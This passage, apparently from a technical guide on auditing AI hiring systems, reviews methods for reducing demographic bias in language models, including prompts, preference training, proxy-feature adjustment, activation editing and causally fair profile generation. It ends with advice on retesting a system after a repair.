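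Instructions are also unreliable when the text states a person's gender. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The carpenter called the nurse because she was late", and asked which person the pronoun meant. They measured *selection bias*, the difference between how often a model chooses an occupation when the pronoun is male and when it is female, and averaged its absolute value over 40 occupations.

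Researchers first measured this bias in the models' raw word probabilities, then again after adding a prompt that set out the task. Across occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher. The same occupations therefore stayed skewed in the same direction, but the bias could still shrink. In Llama 3 70B, for example, average selection bias fell from 22% to 10%.

Sivakumar and colleagues then tried several prompts designed to reduce bias. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B, with accuracy measured on sentences that have only one correct answer:

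| Added to the prompt | Selection bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.8% | 94.9% |
| An instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 94.2% |
| A request for the model to explain and correct its own bias | 29.0% | 94.0% |
| Neutral placeholders, followed by the original words | 5.7% | 90.3% |
| The opposite stereotype ("most flutists are men") | 9.3% | 96.0% |

The placeholder method worked best on this model but made it less accurate. It changed the pattern of bias less in other models, where the correlation with the original bias remained 0.95 for Mistral 7B and 0.93 for Falcon 40B. Stating the opposite stereotype turned Llama 3 8B's correlation negative (−0.47), so it reversed the bias for some occupations. This method also requires the employer to know in advance which stereotypes matter.

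Rotar and colleagues had similarly mixed results with instructions for recommendations. An employer can include a fairness instruction but should test it in the complete prompt, with the real company description and selection rule, and retest it whenever any of these change.

### Preference training

In preference training, people choose the better of two answers and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they chose. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested whether this reduces dialect bias. They trained Llama 3 8B by three different methods on data about helpfulness and harmlessness, then applied Hofmann and colleagues' matched guise test. For each trait t, such as "lazy", they calculated an association score:

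q(t) = average over text pairs of log[p(t | African American English) / p(t | standard English)]

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English. A model that treated the dialects alike would score zero for every trait.

Before training, Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on chosen and rejected answers, raised the average score by 0.175. The standard deviation of the change was only 0.031, so nearly every trait moved by a similar amount and the contrast between them remained. When the prompt named a racial group instead, the average change was −0.365, with a standard deviation of 0.232. Associations with named groups were therefore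 easier to change, though not always for the better.

In tests with unrelated tweets, almost every model also associated less prestigious occupations more with African American English, whether or not the model had received the extra training.

More exposure to the dialect didn't solve the problem. Barnhart and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate 74,806 training examples into African American English, but the overall pattern remained after training on them. This is not very surprising, because the translated examples didn't reward the model for treating the two dialects alike. Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning had a more suitable design because it paired different names with the same correct ranking. A dialect version would pair matched texts in the two dialects with the same correct decision, but Barnhart and colleagues did not test one.

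Some training can also make later repairs harder. When the researchers first trained Llama 3 on 100,000 example answers, preference training then changed its average dialect score by only 0.053. Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had trained far more extensively, came closest to treating traits alike, but it associated nearly all of them more with standard English.

The experiments used small models and trained only a small set of added weights. They are good evidence that ordinary harmlessness data doesn't remove dialect bias, but much weaker evidence about whether data designed to remove it would work.

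### Adjusting a proxy feature

When a screener receives separate fields instead of free text, an employer can alter a revealing field and keep some of its useful information. Sharma proposes a *feature adjuster*, a small program that calculates a correction from a person's other fields and adds it to the revealing one:

adjusted value = original value + g(other fields)

Training looks for the function g that makes this sum as small as possible:

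(highest group share in any region)² + λ × (average squared correction)

The first term is the measure of proxy capacity from Sharma's test, smoothed so that an algorithm can minimise it. The second keeps the adjusted values close to the originals, and λ sets the balance between the two. Training requires data on each person's group, but the finished adjuster doesn't require it for new applicants.

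On artificial data, the adjuster reduced the highest group share by 35% to 72%. When a proxy strongly predicted the outcome, the adjuster kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy the field had added. In the Californian census data, where a lack of schooling pointed to "some other race", one version cut the highest share from 29% to 16%, and the education field kept 77% of its benefit for predicting income. Adding enough random noise to lower the share that far made the field useless.

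The correction can cancel the group difference only if the other fields together contain information about the group. That information is still in the data, and a model that receives all the fields may be able to recover it. The auditor should therefore train a classifier to predict the group from all the adjusted fields together, then check whether the screener's decisions have changed.

The adjusted value is also no longer true of the applicant. A lender might assess someone with twelve years of credit history as if they had nine, which would be hard to justify to a person it turned down. The legality of such adjustments is also unsettled. For free text, Sharma only suggests an equivalent: a classifier would flag revealing text and another program would rewrite it, for example in standard English. Nobody has shown that such rewriting would preserve everything relevant.

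### Editing the model's activations

An employer with access to a model's weights can leave the application alone and change how the model processes it. At each layer, a model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A concept such as race often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so that texts suggesting different races lie at different points along it. Karvonen and Marks moved every text to the same point along the race and gender directions, using a method called *affine concept editing*. They repeated these steps for every layer:

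1. Run invented decision questions from Tamkin and colleagues' study through the model, with cues for two groups, such as Black and White people. Average the activations for each group to get r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by the standard deviation σ of that activation, so that naturally variable activations don't dominate, then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction u.
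3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩). The brackets stand for the same calculation as the similarity score for résumés.
4. When the model processes a real application, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u, making the same correction for race and for gender.

If texts about White people average 4 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 2, the midpoint is 3. For a new résumé with a value of 2.4, the edit raises the value to 3 and leaves everything at right angles to the race direction unchanged. Setting the value to zero is simpler and worked for two models, but it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

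The edit reduced gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all. It also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the invented questions used to find the directions signalled race through names. This supports the idea that the models had been responding to the race that the colleges suggested, and it is the best evidence so far that a repair can reduce bias from a proxy it wasn't built for.

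To measure the effect on general ability, the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They also recorded the share of candidates accepted when the prompt included realistic details:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
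| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma 3 12B. Raising the lower group's rate to close a 12-point gap between two equally large groups would increase the average by only 6 points. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient with everyone. The study didn't measure whether the edited models still chose the better candidates, so an employer would have to check that.

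The method covers only attributes for which someone has found a direction, in this case race (Black or White) and gender (male or female). Employers that use a commercial model through its provider usually can't apply the method, because these providers rarely share the weights.

### Why an edit can miss indirect cues

A model may use partly different components to process the statement "the patient is Asian" and a mention of a Vietnamese interpreter. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for these components in three open models, using sentences from real clinical notes. Some sentences stated the patient's race, and others mentioned only a language or country.

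The researchers trained a separate classifier on the activations for each kind of sentence. They then searched the last four layers for *neurons*, small units that each push the activations in a fixed direction, and picked out those whose direction matched a classifier's. The neurons for stated race were linked to words such as "Asian" and "African", while those for indirect cues were linked to words such as "Russian", "Vietnam" and "Caribbean". The two sets of neurons overlapped only partly, so a repair built from stated labels could miss part of what a model does with a language or a birthplace.

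To test the neurons' influence, Hu and colleagues had the models guess patients' race from indirect cues alone. Llama 3.1 8B misclassified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then made selected neurons act strongly in the opposite direction. Reversing the stated-race neurons eliminated each model's most common wrong answer, but reversing the indirect-cue neurons left some of these errors.

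The stated-race neurons mattered more when the notes contained only indirect cues, probably because the models had to answer with the name of a race, which those neurons help to produce. The same edit might work less well on a hiring model, which answers yes or no. The success rates also overstate how well the edit works. Nearly all the misclassified patients were White, so an edit that merely stopped Llama from answering "Asian" would usually have corrected the answer.

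Stronger edits did more damage. At the mildest setting, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly for every patient in the test, but at the strongest, 63% of its answers named none of the available races.

These results are compatible with those of Karvonen and Marks, whose repair worked for colleges. They edited every layer, while Hu and colleagues changed a few neurons near the end. A college may also affect a model through the same race direction as a name. Dialect could also affect a decision by making an application seem informal, and editing the race direction might not change that. Neither study tested a repair on dialect.

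### Reweighting word senses in retrieval

A retriever needs its own repair. In *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025) built a ranker whose sensitivity to gender they could reduce directly. A Backpack model represents each word by several vectors, called senses, which capture different aspects of the word. The context determines how much each sense contributes.

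To find the most gendered senses, the researchers compared pairs such as "he" and "she". If sense 5 of "he" points in nearly the opposite direction from sense 5 of "she", that sense separates the genders clearly. They averaged this similarity over many pairs and chose the two senses with the lowest values. The ranker then represents position i in a text as:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ mₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of word xⱼ, and α is its context-dependent weight. The multiplier m is λ for the two gendered senses and 1 for all others, so setting λ to 0.5 halves the contribution of the gendered senses without retraining.

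The researchers measured bias on 1,765 searches that did not mention gender, and accuracy on a standard set of searches. *MRR*, one of the accuracy measures, is the average, across searches, of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage.

| Measure, top 10 results | No repair (λ = 1) | Repair (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| MRR | 0.334 | 0.325 |
| NDCG | 0.402 | 0.395 |
| Gender bias, from word frequency | 0.064 | 0.053 |
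| Gender bias, from word presence | 0.047 | 0.039 |

Bias fell by about 17%, while accuracy fell by 2% to 3%. But the bias measure lets opposite biases in different searches cancel out, which probably happened with the gaps that Mousavian and colleagues published. The measure also counts only obviously gendered words such as "she" and "man", and the repair targets senses that were chosen using the same kind of words.

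Afzali and colleagues tested the repair on ranking passages, not people, so nobody yet knows whether it would reduce the effect of Anna's name or her rugby team. An employer also can't add it to an existing retriever, because the method needs a model built this way. The model they tested is small, with 170 million parameters.

### Controlling the facts in generated profiles

A chatbot that writes fictional applicants can give women and men different qualifications, which Plečko's audit method can detect. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, repair this by choosing the facts before the chatbot writes anything:

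1. A language model identifies which facts the request supplies and which it asks for.
2. A statistical model learns from population data how those facts are related.
3. The user obtains a causal diagram of the facts, from a library or from another language model.
4. The user chooses which effects of sex or race to remove and which to keep as a business necessity, and the software adjusts the data to match.
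5. The software draws a set of facts from the adjusted data, and the chatbot writes a story around them.

For example, a user could remove the direct effect of sex on salary but keep the indirect effect through education. The method can therefore address both direct and indirect effects, and it works with commercial models because it doesn't need access to their weights.

In tests with four models, targeting direct effects on intermediate facts, such as income in stories that later mention drug use, reduced the average direct effect from 5.59 to 0.75 percentage points. Targeting indirect effects reduced the average indirect effect from 3.33 to 1.04 points. Across all the facts tested, the targeted effect shrank in 169 of 176 comparisons, and it was already small in the other seven.

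These results mostly confirm that the adjusted data were fair and that the chatbots used the facts they received, since between 98.7% and almost 100% of those facts appeared correctly in the stories. Okanović and colleagues did not measure tone, so they would not have detected a story that gave a woman the right salary but described her in stereotyped terms.

The method also needs representative population data and a credible causal diagram. A full correction may require overwriting facts that the user supplied, such as an applicant's education. No employer should do that, so the method suits invented profiles better than real applications.

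### Retesting after a repair

The auditor should run the same applications through the system before and after the repair, using the full prompt that the employer will use. The retest has four parts:

1. *Stated attributes.* Change "male" to "female" in otherwise identical applications. If the employer has deleted these labels, check that none remain in any field, photo or summary.
2. *Cues that played no part in the repair.* If the developers built the repair from names, test colleges, languages, hobbies and dialect, as well as a new list of names. A repair that works only on the original names has not solved the wider problem.
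3. *Control edits.* Replace a name with another from the same group, reword a sentence and change the line breaks. If the repaired model reacts more strongly to these edits than before, the repair has made it less stable.
4. *Accuracy for each group.* Measure how often the system accepts qualified applicants and rejects unqualified ones, separately for women and men and for each racial group. Count invalid answers too.

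A repair can close a gap between groups by making the system worse. Suppose a system accepts 80% of qualified men and 70% of qualified women. One repair raises the women's rate to 80%, and another lowers the men's to 70%. Both remove the gap, but the second does so only by rejecting a larger share of qualified men.

A *sham repair* is a useful further control. When Sivakumar and colleagues replaced their statements of the opposite stereotype with irrelevant ones, such as "all people are alive", average selection bias stayed at about 29%. The improvement from the original statements therefore came from their content, not merely from adding a sentence. For an edit to activations, the auditor can apply the same change along a randomly chosen direction. If that reduces the gap just as much, the original edit may be working by generally disrupting the model.

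The auditor also needs to test the improvement itself. Suppose the gap was 3.0 points before the repair and 1.4 points afterwards, each with a margin of error of 1.6. The first gap is statistically significant and the second isn't, but the repair may still have done nothing, because the difference between them is also only 1.6 points. For each application, let D be the score of the male version minus the score of the female version. The improvement is then:

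R = average of (D before − D after)

A confidence interval for R that excludes zero is evidence that the repair changed the gap. The auditor must also check that the remaining gap is small, since a repair that overshoots can produce a large R and a new bias in the opposite direction.

A model that passes a bias test once may fail it later, because a new model version or job advertisement can bring the bias back. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, adding a paragraph from a careers page brought it back.
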